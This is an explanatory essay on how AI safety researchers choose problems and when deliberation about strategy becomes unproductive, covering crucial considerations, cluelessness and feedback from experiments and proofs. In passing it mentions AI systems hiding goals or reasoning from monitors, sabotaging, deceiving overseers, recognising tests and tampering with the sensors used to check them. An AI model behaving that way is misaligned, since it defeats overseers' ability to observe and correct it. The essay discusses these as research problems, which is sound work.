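# Unproductive strategic deliberation among AI safety researchers

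## What makes strategic deliberation unproductive

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Most of it is object-level work, meaning work on a specific problem, such as running an experiment, proving a theorem, building an evaluation (a test of what a model can do or tends to do) or drafting a policy. Before and between projects, researchers also have to decide which problem to take on and why solving it would reduce the risk, which is called strategic deliberation. Everyone in the field does some of it, and some people think most researchers do far too little. But some researchers spend months on it, or return to it every few weeks, without choosing better problems as a result.

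The reasoning usually takes the form of a theory of change, the steps by which a researcher expects a piece of work to lead to a better outcome. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of the field's projects, includes a short example for pragmatic interpretability, which uses lightweight tools to look inside a model. In this account, researchers apply their interpretability skills to a concrete safety problem and quickly develop tools for monitoring and control, which then help address real dangers such as a model's hidden goals. Any of these steps can fail. The tools may stop working on more capable models, companies may not install them, or the main danger may be something other than hidden goals.

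Pragmatic interpretability is also an example of a research agenda, a connected set of problems and methods that a researcher pursues over months or years. A researcher who picks an agenda is betting on a theory of change. The bet is hard to reverse, because someone who switches produces little while learning the new agenda.

### Why the choice falls to individuals

AI safety has no paradigm, in Thomas Kuhn's sense of a set of shared assumptions, that most of its researchers accept. In a mature field with such assumptions, such as computational complexity, a new paper usually delivers a familiar kind of result, such as a lower bound or an algorithm, and trained readers know how to value it. The textbook chapter *AI Safety is Challenging* describes AI safety as pre-paradigmatic, with researchers disagreeing about the core problems and the main threat models (accounts of how the harm would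 come about). Researchers who think an AI takeover is more likely have reason to study deception in models, while those who expect a progressive loss of control might do better to study how companies and governments hand decisions over to AI systems.

Some of this disagreement comes from limited knowledge of AI safety. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about core safety concepts, and that those least familiar with them are also the least worried about AI risk. This explains part of the wide spread in expert opinion, but it hardly explains disagreements among specialists who have all read the same arguments.

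Safety researchers also have no direct measure of how much risk a paper removed. A company can tell from its sales when a product is bad, but a safety project can attract users, citations and grants while doing nothing about the danger that prompted it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and reported a high level of expert agreement on what research matters most. But its priorities are as varied as evaluations that still work when a model can recognise a test, screening of commercial DNA orders, and shared reporting of cyber incidents. A researcher can accept the whole list and still not know what to work on next.

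In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank research areas. They had 53 experts rate areas from a list of 105 for importance and for tractability, which they defined as whether about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The top area's position is based on only three ratings of importance and four of tractability, so the order should not be given much weight, and O'Brien and colleagues themselves call the results directional. It may matter more to someone choosing a project that 52 of the 53 experts named at least one area they considered both important and tractable, although they were rating their own specialities, which people tend to think well of. If that is roughly right, there are plenty of good options but no reliable ranking of them. Where several options are about equally good, spending more time comparing them has little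 benefit.

Researchers can also defer, adopting another person's view of what matters without working through the reasons for it. This saves time, but they still have to decide whom to trust. Skill at research is only moderate evidence of skill at strategy, because experiments help researchers correct their mistakes quickly, while mistakes about long-range strategy may go uncorrected for years.

### The definition

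Strategic deliberation is unproductive if, given what the researcher could know beforehand, the expected improvement in the choice does not justify the delay. It is also unproductive if the process cannot improve the choice.

A process that cannot improve the choice is a case where the expected improvement is zero, but it deserves separate mention because people can recognise it without estimating anything. For example, a researcher can see that rereading the same four essays won't improve their choice if they are getting no new facts and have no plan to talk to anyone who disagrees. A process can also change a choice without improving it, as when a researcher's plan changes to match the opinion of whoever sat next to them at lunch.

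Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson apply much the same standard to strategy research, their term for high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. They consider it worthwhile only if it significantly improves the understanding of which actions are valuable, insignificant or harmful, and if the information can be obtained with reasonable effort. Thinking about an enormously important question can still be a waste if no amount of thought available to the person will settle it.

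A toy calculation shows how to weigh further deliberation against starting work. Suppose a researcher has funding for twelve months. She can start on plan A today, at one unit of progress a month, or first spend a month comparing it with plan B. If she then switches to B, she will make one and a half units of progress a month. Starting at once gives 12 units. If she puts the chance of switching at one in ten, thinking first gives an expected 11 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5) = 11.55 units, so she should start plan A. If she puts it at one in four, thinking first gives an expected 12.375 units, so she should make the comparison. Decision theorists have a fuller account based on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning or thinking more before making it.

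Deliberation that changed nothing may still have been worth doing. If a month of deliberation has a one in four chance of changing the plan, then three times out of four it ends with plan A unchanged and four weeks late. A colleague looking back might call that month wasted, even though it was a good bet. Hindsight can also make deliberation look more useful than it was. A researcher who frets aimlessly all winter and then hears of a better project by chance was lucky, and the fretting did not contribute.

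Anyone can excuse their deliberation by claiming they expected it to help, and refuting that claim takes a series of outcomes. If the researcher gives herself a one-in-four chance of switching on each of twelve separate occasions and never switches, either her estimates were too high or an event with a probability of about 3 percent has occurred.

The harm from delay depends heavily on how much time a person thinks is left. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, on how someone expecting artificial general intelligence to take off within two years might feel: "We can't be standing around writing." The toy figures support this feeling, since with four months left instead of twelve, a month spent comparing A and B is worthwhile only if the chance of switching exceeds two in three. But urgency is also a reason to deliberate,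 because it leaves fewer chances to recover from a poor choice, and if the gap between A and B is large enough, the month is worth spending even with four months left.

All of this applies to stretches of thinking, not to people or questions. Time spent on a question may be productive in the first week but no longer by the tenth. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* that he used to ask colleagues whether they wanted to spend another 100 hours on a question or write down their best guess, list the question for later and move on. He says that spending the 100 hours was sometimes the right choice.

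### Four forms

Strategic deliberation is unproductive in four main ways. Endless reorientation is repeatedly reopening the question of what to work on after provisionally settling it. Theorising without feedback is developing ideas without exposing them to experiments, proof attempts, predictions or critics that could show them wrong. Churn is repeatedly switching between agendas before any of them has had time to produce results. Strategy writing that leads to no action is producing plans and vision documents that don't change what anyone does.

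These forms of unproductive deliberation often occur together. In *I'm never satisfied*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a cycle she repeated over a decade of work, mostly at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She would throw herself into a grand plan, conclude after 6 to 18 months that its theory of change had big holes, search desperately for something better for 2 to 4 months, and begin again. By these figures, she spent roughly a tenth to two-fifths of her time searching, though the projects she dropped may have been the larger loss. Nothing she built lasted two years, and the searches left behind dozens of vision documents that never became projects. Doubt about each plan led to a search, which produced more documents and a new plan that she came to doubt in the same way. This is one person's account, written during one of the low phases, and a reader who replied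 thought her impact looked huge from outside.

A researcher who drops a project after eight months often does not learn whether its theory of change was sound, so the next round of deliberation starts with no more evidence than the last and relies on theory instead. When somebody thinks of a new crucial consideration, one that would reverse or greatly change the plan if true, there is no feedback to test it against, so it is as hard to dismiss as to confirm.

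### Five hard cases

When a researcher deliberates for six months and keeps her original plan, whether the time was well spent depends on what was at stake and what could have changed her mind. On the toy figures above, six months of deliberation could never be worthwhile for someone with a one-year grant. Even if she were certain to find the better plan, she would produce 9 units in the remaining six months, compared with 12 from following the original plan all year. For someone choosing an agenda for the next ten years, the same six months are worthwhile if the chance of switching is a little over one in ten. That threshold is not hard to meet if the researcher does things that could show the plan is wrong, such as running a small pilot study or talking at length with its best critic. If nothing she did could have changed her mind, the six months were unproductive however long the agenda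 was to run. If her answer had settled by the end of the second month, the last four months need a separate justification.

A researcher who changes plans three times in two years may look indecisive but still be deliberating productively, provided each change responded to a real event and gained more than was lost by starting over. The 2026 essay *Have we already lost?* lists some events that could qualify: timelines have shortened, which hurts any plan that needed the extra years, and several ambitious technical agendas that were going strong in 2024 have not succeeded in a big way. Deliberation is supposed to lead researchers to drop plans whose premises have failed. But something happens in AI every week, so anyone who wants to switch can find an event to justify it. A fair check is whether the researcher would have agreed beforehand that such an event ought to change the plan.

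A professional strategist who works out how a funder should divide a budget is doing object-level work in the sense used here, even though the output is strategy, because the budget is a specific problem. People disagree about how far this extends. In the discussion under the essay by Rozendal and colleagues, a critic welcomed work that immediately helps a funder decide but was pessimistic about outside researchers who ask in the abstract how to divide resources between existential risks. Kristoffersson replied that valuable strategy research can rest on a fairly small amount of data and practical detail, though not on none. Under the definition, neither has to be right in general, because the test is whether the work could improve somebody's decision. A strategist can still deliberate unproductively by endlessly reconsidering which strategic question to study.

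A theorist who proves theorems but runs no experiments is doing object-level work, not deliberating unproductively about strategy. The work comes with feedback, because proofs fail and counterexamples turn up. The experts whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed tended to rank practical evaluation and monitoring above theory, but that is a judgement about priorities, and a theorist can be wrong about priorities without deliberating badly. A proof doesn't establish that its assumptions hold for the AI systems people actually build. If the theorist never tests that part of the theory of change, there may be a real problem with the reasons for the work, but not with the absence of experiments.

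The last case is the person who keeps deliberating because deciding is frightening. This is usually unproductive, because the person is waiting to feel sure and may never feel that way. But frightened people can think productively, so a better guide than motive is credal resilience, which is how little one expects one's confidence in a claim to change with more thought or information. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *credal resilience*, new evidence is more likely to change one's confidence when resilience is low, so information is usually more valuable then. Someone who was 60 percent confident in a plan in March, has talked to everyone worth talking to, and is still 60 percent confident in June has little to gain from another month of deliberation. If each conversation still changes the person's confidence a good deal, and the decision would be hard to undo, then the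 fear has some basis and the person should probably keep deliberating for a while.

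## Endless reorientation: why the question of what to do keeps reopening

Most of what a researcher learns while carrying out a plan leads her only to adjust it. If an experiment takes longer than she expected, or another group publishes first, she changes the schedule or the method. A crucial consideration, by contrast, would make her drop the plan or do the opposite. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compares finding one to being a hiker who is working out how much water to pour away to lighten his load, and then notices that the magnet in his compass has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so he can't rely on his earlier reasoning about the route.

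For someone trying to do the most good overall, Bostrom defines a crucial consideration more exactly, as one that radically changes the expected value of achieving some high-level subgoal, such as getting a technology developed sooner. He worries that one often follows another, and he calls a series of them that point in opposite directions about the same subgoal a deliberation ladder. Funding nanotechnology, for example, looks good because of its uses in medicine and clean energy, then bad because it could produce new weapons. It looks good again because less responsible people would otherwise build it first, then bad again because the responsible people already lead and more money would only shorten the time to prepare. Bostrom adds three more considerations and sees no clear reason to think they are the last.

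One such ladder in AI safety concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Suppose a safety researcher in 2020 plans to improve RLHF. The plan looks good at first, since a model that learns what people want is less likely to do things they don't want. But RLHF also makes models more useful, which draws money into AI. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, a history of how safety researchers advanced AI capabilities, counts the launch of ChatGPT among the events that sped up AI the most. Now the plan looks harmful. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, has argued that avoiding it would create an overhang (a backlog of easy progress), with people underestimating AI for longer and then advancing it more abruptly. That makes the plan look good again. Ngo objects that doing things earlier normally lets people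 do more later, especially if progress compounds, which makes the plan look harmful again. Christiano also thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF, in which case the safety benefit outweighs the small harm. Ngo responds by citing OpenAI's report that its labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it.

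A researcher who stopped at any point in these five reversals would have had a decent reason for her view and would soon have met a decent objection to it.

Bostrom thinks ladders like these are less common in private life, because billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a successful career and have learned a lot from it. Nobody has comparable experience of improving the whole long-term future. He also suspects that humanity is close to a pivotal period and has only recently acquired some of the tools for thinking about it, which would explain why new crucial considerations keep turning up. If he is right, a safety researcher with a narrower aim, such as helping one company catch sabotage by its own model, should expect a shorter ladder than one who asks whether her work improves the future as a whole.

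### The argument for looking further

The ladders suggest a simple argument for never quite settling on a plan. An undiscovered consideration could reverse the plan, and the stakes are so enormous that spending years on harmful work would be terrible. The researcher should therefore keep looking for such considerations.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion also assumes that by looking further, the researcher would find the consideration in time to use it and would judge it correctly. People rarely state this assumption.

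Large stakes do not remove the need for this premise. Suppose a researcher has twelve months and a plan that does one unit of good a month if it is sound, and one unit of harm a month if some undiscovered consideration reverses it. She thinks the chance of a reversal is one in five. If she starts at once, the expected good is 12 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 7.2 units. She could instead search for a flaw for a month and, if she finds one, switch to a plan that does one unit of good a month. If the search has a chance *q* of finding a flaw that exists, the expected good is 11 × (0.6 + 0.4*q*) units, which is more than 7.2 only when *q* is above about 14 percent. Multiplying all the units by a billion does not change that threshold, because it increases the harm from a mistake and the good lost to a month's delay by the same factor.

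If she instead puts the chance of a reversal at two in five, the plan's expected value is so low that losing a month of it hardly matters, and searching is worthwhile if *q* is above about 2 percent. So the argument has some force for someone who thinks her plan is about as likely to harm as to help, provided there is a plan worth switching to.

*q* depends on where she has already looked. It may be quite high for a newcomer who has not yet spoken to anyone who thinks her agenda is harmful. It is probably much lower for someone who knows the standard objections and is waiting for a new one to occur to her. People have discovered reversing considerations before, but those discoveries were made across a whole community over many years, so they are weak evidence of what one person will find by June.

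Finding a flaw is also worth less than the calculation assumes. In the toy example, finding it settles the matter, but on a ladder of crucial considerations, the next one may reverse the conclusion again. Because new crucial considerations occasionally turn up, Bostrom advises people to assume that the change in expected value is probably smaller than it first appears. He recommends investing in more analysis, which is his own line of work, and avoiding hasty actions that cannot be undone. He also suggests giving more weight to near-term objectives while the larger question remains unstable.

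### Cluelessness

Finding more considerations might not settle the question of what to do. In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) argues that we cannot tell whether any action has better total consequences than any other. He derives this cluelessness from our unawareness of many possible consequences of our actions, which have either not occurred to us or occurred to us only vaguely.

His argument has three premises. The first is normative and concerns impartial altruism, which gives weight to everyone's welfare, however distant. To prefer action A to action B on those grounds, a person needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems like the sort of thing that helps. The second premise is conceptual. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough,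 she has no reason to expect the idealised self to rate A above B, below it or equal to it. The third premise is the empirical claim that our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions, because the biggest effects depend on things nobody has experienced, like superintelligence and space colonisation. If all three premises hold, impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer any action to any other.

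DiGiovanni does not think a little more thought would fix this, because in his view there is no single correct estimate that careful thinkers would gradually approach. When a reader asked whether humans would always be clueless, he answered that much more evidence and better concepts might make some comparisons possible, but that both seem really hard to get. So a researcher who accepts the argument has no impartial reason to stay in AI safety, to leave it, or to spend another month on the question.

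She may still have other reasons, since DiGiovanni points out that honesty and compassion can guide people who are clueless about total consequences. He also thinks it matters where the argument fails, if it does. Someone who sets aside all the effects she is clueless about should arguably work on near-term problems, while someone who insists on a best guess about everything should take even very exotic considerations into account. Working through the argument once could therefore change what a person does, but it is less clear what she would gain from repeating it every winter.

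A natural reply is that one has to act anyway. DiGiovanni quotes Nate Soares, who says that delaying a decision and gathering more information are themselves part of the bet. DiGiovanni responds that having to choose does not show that impartial altruism favours either option. He seems right, but Soares's point still matters for someone stuck in reorientation. Deliberating is one of the options, and its consequences are as hard to trace as those of the others, even though it can feel like a neutral way to wait until the uncertainty clears.

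Ngo instead argues that people lack precise models and are unaware of some possibilities even in fairly simple real-world problems. They are presumably not clueless there, so Ngo asks why they would be clueless about doing good impartially. DiGiovanni answers that coarse understanding becomes a problem when comparing options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that the impartial good is well past that point while ordinary decisions are not. The strength of this answer depends heavily on how arbitrary those choices are, and DiGiovanni accepts that disagreements about the empirical premise rest partly on intuitions that are hard to spell out.

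Changing the decision rule may not help much. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* proposes choosing the option whose worst case is less bad, rather than one that is better in every scenario. This rule also produces a tie when the essay applies it to whether to pause AI development.

Narrowing the goal looks more promising. A reader of another essay on these doubts observed that preventing extinction looks good from many moral perspectives if one considers people alive today and the next few generations, even if its effects on the far future are indeterminate. But a person who reasons this way has to compare AI safety with other work that clearly helps in the near term, such as reducing extreme poverty.

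### Failures nobody notices

Doing the work and seeing how it turns out may not get a researcher off the ladder, because failure can be hard to detect. In *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, Luc Brinkman and colleagues (2026) describe "hidden failure", in which a project fails to help, or makes things worse, without the people running it realising. They treat impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. Low effectiveness is much harder to see than low adoption, which is fairly easy to spot because nobody uses the tool or reads the paper.

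The question of what to do keeps reopening even for people whose work is going well, partly because a successful project gives them little evidence that they chose the right problem. They therefore have little to weigh against the next clever objection. But deliberation can also fail without anyone noticing. A researcher who spends the spring talking herself out of a good plan gets no signal that she was wrong, and she may well feel that she has been responsible.

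Brinkman and colleagues think most people would benefit from spending more time thinking about their impact, though they warn against analysis paralysis. They also say that experts can often give specific reasons why a particular project is unlikely to help. Some people therefore miss problems with their projects that experts can see, and a few conversations may be enough to reveal these problems.

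Their essay opens with the claim that Holden Karnofsky thinks there is a 49 percent chance that his actions are making things worse. This paraphrases an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that Brinkman and colleagues also quote, and his own words are less exact. He thought odds of 60 to 40 might be reasonable for work with a small scope. For the scale of impact that draws most people into AI, he thought the odds were worse than 51 to 49 and would sink towards "50+ε%" as people learned of more considerations. He also called AI safety a great cause and said he was excited to work in it.

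These odds don't require him to stop. A 51 percent chance of doing some amount of good and a 49 percent chance of doing an equal amount of harm has an expected value of 2 percent of that amount, which may be a great deal if the amount is vast. The odds also give little help in choosing between projects. If they apply to every ambitious project in AI safety, a researcher who switches from one to another still faces the same odds.

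Jesse Clifton drew a more drastic conclusion. He led the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, he explained that he was leaving because he had become increasingly convinced, over about a year, that "we are clueless about the sign" of work meant to reduce that risk, that is, whether it lowers or raises expected total suffering. The other researchers on the organisation's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. According to the Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), he stepped down in January 2025, and the organisation continued both empirical and conceptual research under new leaders.

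Brinkman and colleagues present Clifton's reasons as similar to Karnofsky's, but Karnofsky thinks the odds are slightly better than even, which is a reason to act, while Clifton thinks we can't tell whether they are better or worse than even. Clifton is also a poor example of endless reorientation, since he stopped deliberating and changed what he did. Whether he was right depends on whether an argument like DiGiovanni's is sound, and colleagues who presumably knew the same arguments were divided.

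People who are less sure can go back and forth between these two positions. In *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, Johan describes working only on AI safety for two years and, after much thought, coming to doubt that the work does good in expectation. He cites Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI, which was meant to help but may have raised the risk. He recommends spreading effort over several moral views and causes, for instance by earning money to donate. A reader pointed out that Johan seemed to switch between thinking AI safety was barely good in expectation and having no idea whether it was good. Only the first view could support his advice, the reader said, because someone with no idea whether a cause helps has no reason to give it any share of their effort. Johan agreed that he had switched, and said he was in fact clueless about AI safety. He suggested that caring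 for one's family or for local animals might be safer, then noticed that even helping a child who has fallen off a skateboard could turn out badly decades later.

Doubts like this spread. This one began as a reason to reconsider one career, but it soon applied to every act of kindness, so it could no longer help him choose a career.

Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled grappling for several months with whether to leave AI safety, and going through a small identity crisis over it. They stayed, partly because they thought advanced AI would arrive anyway, shaped by people who would on average care less and think less carefully. But they also made the same case for looking further, arguing that research into which strategies are robust would be worthwhile even with a 99 percent chance of being entirely clueless and a 1 percent chance of identifying a few good strategies.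 The 1 percent is made up, and the benefit depends on whether this particular researcher would be good at finding such strategies.

### Reasons that come too easily

A search can also leave a researcher worse off by turning up bad reasons that look like good ones. Ngo argues that this happened in alignment research as people came to justify it by its expected consequences. The future could unfold in so many ways that almost any line of work would help in some of them, and almost any past work looks helpful under some story of how things would have gone without it. A researcher who wants a prestigious job, or who badly wants to matter, can easily dwell on the scenarios that suit her.

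Overhang arguments are Ngo's main example. He says people picked whichever input to AI progress they wanted to speed up, such as algorithms or investment, and assumed that another input would limit progress later, even though other safety researchers were finding reasons to speed up that other input. He also remembers John Schulman of OpenAI arguing that WebGPT, a model that browsed the internet, was an alignment project, roughly because looking things up would make models more honest. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, faults himself too. He found that he had once strongly downvoted a post about the lack of criticism of AI companies, and he thinks he did it because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

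His history is one participant's account of other people's motives, and it doesn't establish that the overhang arguments were mistaken. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he can't reliably do the large-scale reasoning about consequences needed to judge that. Still, if earnest and intelligent people so often reached conclusions that suited their employers, a researcher should put less trust in conclusions that suit her, including conclusions in favour of leaving a project. If she is bored with her work, she can easily find a consideration against it and may mistake her boredom for rigour.

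The toy example shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose there is still a one in five chance that the plan is harmful, and that a month's search has an even chance of finding the flaw if there is one, which is generous. Without false alarms, searching first would be worth 8.8 units, compared with 7.2 for starting at once. But if there is also a one in ten chance that the search leads her to replace a sound plan with a harmful one, searching first is worth 11 × 0.64 = 7.04 units, slightly less than starting at once. Someone who spends the month gathering considerations alone and in a low mood could easily have a higher rate of false alarms.

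### What should reopen a plan

Some news should make researchers reconsider their plans. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who moved from technical safety research into policy, once argued on Twitter that evaluations of AI models might do more harm than good. He argued that they took people away from other work and risked making companies look safer than they were, because no external evaluation had ever blocked or postponed a deployment. Two years later, the EU AI Act had created legal limits that gave evaluations some force, and his organisation was conducting evaluations for the Act.

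His objection had been that companies faced no consequences when an evaluation went badly. A new law changed that, at least on paper, as he says himself. He could not have got the same result by thinking harder about evaluations. The law also made evaluations more attractive relative to his organisation's other options. He may still be wrong, and he notes that some people he respects still think the evaluation regime might be bad for safety, but he had good reason to reconsider the question.

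Progress in AI can provide the same kind of grounds. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which a model fails half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that METR's tasks could not give reliable measurements beyond 16 hours. A researcher who had planned in early 2025 to track dangerous abilities for several years with tasks that take an hour or two should have reopened that plan. A researcher proving theorems about how an AI system would treat an instruction to shut down may have had no reason to reopen hers, unless she needed more years than she now expected to have.

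What the researcher already expected also matters. If she assumed that the length of these tasks would double every few months, she learns almost nothing from a new model that fits the trend, however impressive it is. A clear break from the trend, in either direction, should make her reconsider her plan.

New arguments deserve much the same treatment as new facts. An argument that a particular monitoring technique would teach models to hide their reasoning affects only that technique, and somebody can test it. A researcher working on the technique should probably stop and look into it. It is harder to say who should look into DiGiovanni's argument. It applies equally to any two ambitious safety agendas, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. But it could decide the choice between AI safety and work whose benefits are close at hand, so someone facing that choice has a reason to work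 through it properly once.

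## Theorising without feedback

Armchair theorising is work in which nothing could show the author to be wrong. A researcher who has settled on a problem and stopped reconsidering it can still learn very little from a year of such work, because she never tests her ideas.

Theoretical work can be tested without experiments if its claims are precise. If a mathematician conjectures that every agent meeting certain exact conditions will resist being switched off, one counterexample would refute her, and she can look for it on paper. Someone who writes that advanced AI will tend to develop goal-like structure can't be refuted until he says which structures would not count as goal-like. Running experiments doesn't guarantee useful feedback either. If a researcher would read a positive result as support for her theory, and a negative one as a sign that today's models are too weak to show the effect,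 she can't learn anything about the theory from either result.

Claims often become unfalsifiable gradually. A critic finds a counterexample, the author explains that she meant something narrower, and after five or six such repairs, each reasonable, the claim no longer rules anything out. She can partly guard against this by writing down, before she starts, what result would make her give up the idea and roughly when she would expect to see it.

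### Kinds of feedback

Proof attempts and counterexamples are usually the checks that take the least effort. A proof attempt can fail in an afternoon, and the step where it fails often reveals an assumption that the claim needed. A correct proof is about as reliable as anything in research, but it only establishes what follows from its assumptions. A counterexample may turn up within minutes, and a sound one disproves a general claim. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence for the claim, particularly if only the author has looked. Some alignment researchers therefore recommend a game in which one player proposes a way to make an AI system safe and the other tries to break it. After each break, they ask what other proposals would fail for the same reason.

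A toy model is a small artificial case that isolates one idea, and building one may take hours or days. Toy models are better for refuting ideas than for confirming them, because improvements in deep learning often disappear on larger and more realistic tasks. One group of safety researchers spent several months trying without success to learn human values with Bayesian neural networks, which estimate their own uncertainty. A few months later, an engineer at the same lab found that many of these methods, including the group's own, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions. Trying such a problem at the start would probably have saved the group most of those months.

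Making a prediction takes almost no effort, but it can take years to find out whether it was right. A prediction tests a theory only if it is specific, follows from the theory, and isn't something other people already expect. Someone with a new theory of agency learns nothing about it by correctly predicting that next year's models will be more capable.

A colleague at a whiteboard can find a flaw in an argument in ten minutes, while formal review takes months. Transformer reports that AI moves too fast for traditional peer-reviewed publication to keep up, and that machine learning researchers have largely turned to preprints. Formal review is also noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) recounts that the machine learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions,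 and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A theorist should therefore give more weight to a specific objection, which she can check herself, than to a verdict. She also needs some critics who don't share her assumptions, since critics who share them will probably miss the same flaws she did.

Experiments on real models take from a day to several months. They can produce results that nobody would have imagined, and a well-run experiment is fairly reliable evidence about the system it tests. It doesn't show whether the result also holds for a much more capable system, and people who disagree about the place of theory in AI safety mostly disagree about whether to infer that it does.

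### The argument for testing early

Lawrence Chan, in *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, tells people who do machine learning research to touch reality as soon as possible. He counts anything that really checks the researcher's beliefs, such as an experiment or a formalism exact enough to yield new and non-trivial theorems. He thinks newcomers' ideas are very likely to be bad, because so much of what experts know about machine learning is unwritten. The published results they build on may also be wrong, or may depend on quirks of the original setup. In his view, people put off testing mainly because it is tedious, whereas thinking up and discussing ideas is fun.

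Chan warns that some readers need the opposite advice. By the end of 2024 he no longer actively recommended his own, partly because safety researchers had turned strongly towards experiments.

According to a more sweeping version of the argument, common in 2023, aligning AI is itself a machine learning problem, and nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks that nobody derived from theory. On this view, researchers studying decision theory or idealised agents in isolation from real systems were unlikely to solve anything. Researchers who had treated image recognition as a problem in applied mathematics had also had to abandon that approach. An early mistake in an untested theory can also affect everything that follows, because each step depends on the one before.

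This history is evidence, but people who build more capable models can measure whether a trick has lowered the error rate, which is roughly what they want, while safety researchers have no such measure of the risk they remove. RLHF works fairly well while people can judge the answers, but even many who favour experiments expect it to fail once people can't judge them. A technique can therefore pass every test available today and still give false reassurance.

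### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth (2021), in *The Plan*, takes this worry much further. Improving something step by step works only if one can tell whether each step brings the goal closer, and he thinks alignment researchers can't yet tell. Increasing the range of gliders, for example, will not get anyone to the moon. He says researchers don't yet know which questions to ask about agency (roughly, what makes something a system that pursues goals), which approximations work, or what they can safely ignore. He therefore expects little from improving whatever measure of alignment they choose now.

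Wentworth still wants theorists to build things. He recommends taking a confusing concept and trying to engineer something that handles it robustly. His example is the failed attempts to build amplifiers, which led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. His own goal is a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that would reliably measure high-level concepts, such as a neural network's concept of a tree. He also considers getting a theory to work in practice part of doing theory, since a theorist whose theory fails in practice is still confused.

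*The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that demanding visible progress sends people to easy problems. It describes two hypothetical newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves into technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge between them. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happened with hundreds of people, the field would fill with people like Bob, whether or not debate was the right thing to study.

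A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Wentworth thinks she flinches first and justifies it afterwards, perhaps by telling herself that the easier version is a useful step.

These people are invented, and Wentworth says he is assuming that most of the field works on easy problems. He also grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The story about Alice and Bob is still plausible, because funders can see outputs far more easily than importance. Carol's story is harder to apply. If she defends her choice, Wentworth would call the defence a rationalisation, and if somebody refuted it, he would expect her to find another. Nothing she could say would count against the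 diagnosis, so it's a poor way to judge anyone else's work, although Carol might do well to ask herself whether it is true.

Wentworth did attach dates to his own plan, which let other people check it. In 2021 he hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions in the first half of 2022, and he expected to have a workable paradigm in about five years, whether or not anyone else adopted it. The algorithms seem to have taken much longer, since his mathematics did not handle approximation well until late 2023, and he then turned to closing the gap between theory and practice. The five years end in late 2026. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he reports that the plan has not changed much and still begins with sorting out fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction.

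A missed date is evidence that the work is harder than its author believed, though it doesn't refute the theory. It is less clear what would show that Wentworth chose the wrong problem. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he says he aims at bottlenecks common to many possible plans and is not really trying to make one particular plan happen. His work can therefore remain useful if one plan fails, but that failure would also provide little evidence of whether he has found the right bottleneck.

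### Where they disagree

Chan accepts theorems as contact with reality and Wentworth wants devices that work, so both want ideas to be tested. They seem to differ mainly over how much a newcomer can learn from the tests available now, which depends partly on how one expects AI to develop. If it develops gradually and people can correct problems as they appear, experiments on today's models are good practice for what comes next. But many of these experiments don't address the worst problems if those appear only once a system can deceive the people overseeing it.

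A researcher who isn't sure which is true can look for an experiment whose result matters either way. She might use theory to pick a method that doesn't depend on people judging the answers, such as one that looks inside the model for signs of dishonesty without using human labels, and then test it on a current model. If the method fails even there, she has learned something important with little effort, but if it succeeds, she still has to argue that it would keep working.

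People also disagree about whether argument is a good enough check. Some defenders of conceptual work say that a philosophical argument or a broken proposal is good feedback, and that alignment is hard because essential concepts are missing. They point out that a lack of feedback was not what kept Euclid from starting on algebraic topology. One reply is that many researchers are bad at controlling their confirmation bias, and nothing forces people to admit that their arguments have failed. Another is that working on an abstract, enormous goal can be a comfortable way to avoid visible failure.

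How much this matters depends on the person. A theorist who has dropped several favourite ideas after hearing objections has some evidence that argument corrects her. One who has never dropped any should look for a check that relies less on her own judgement, such as a formal proof or code that has to run.

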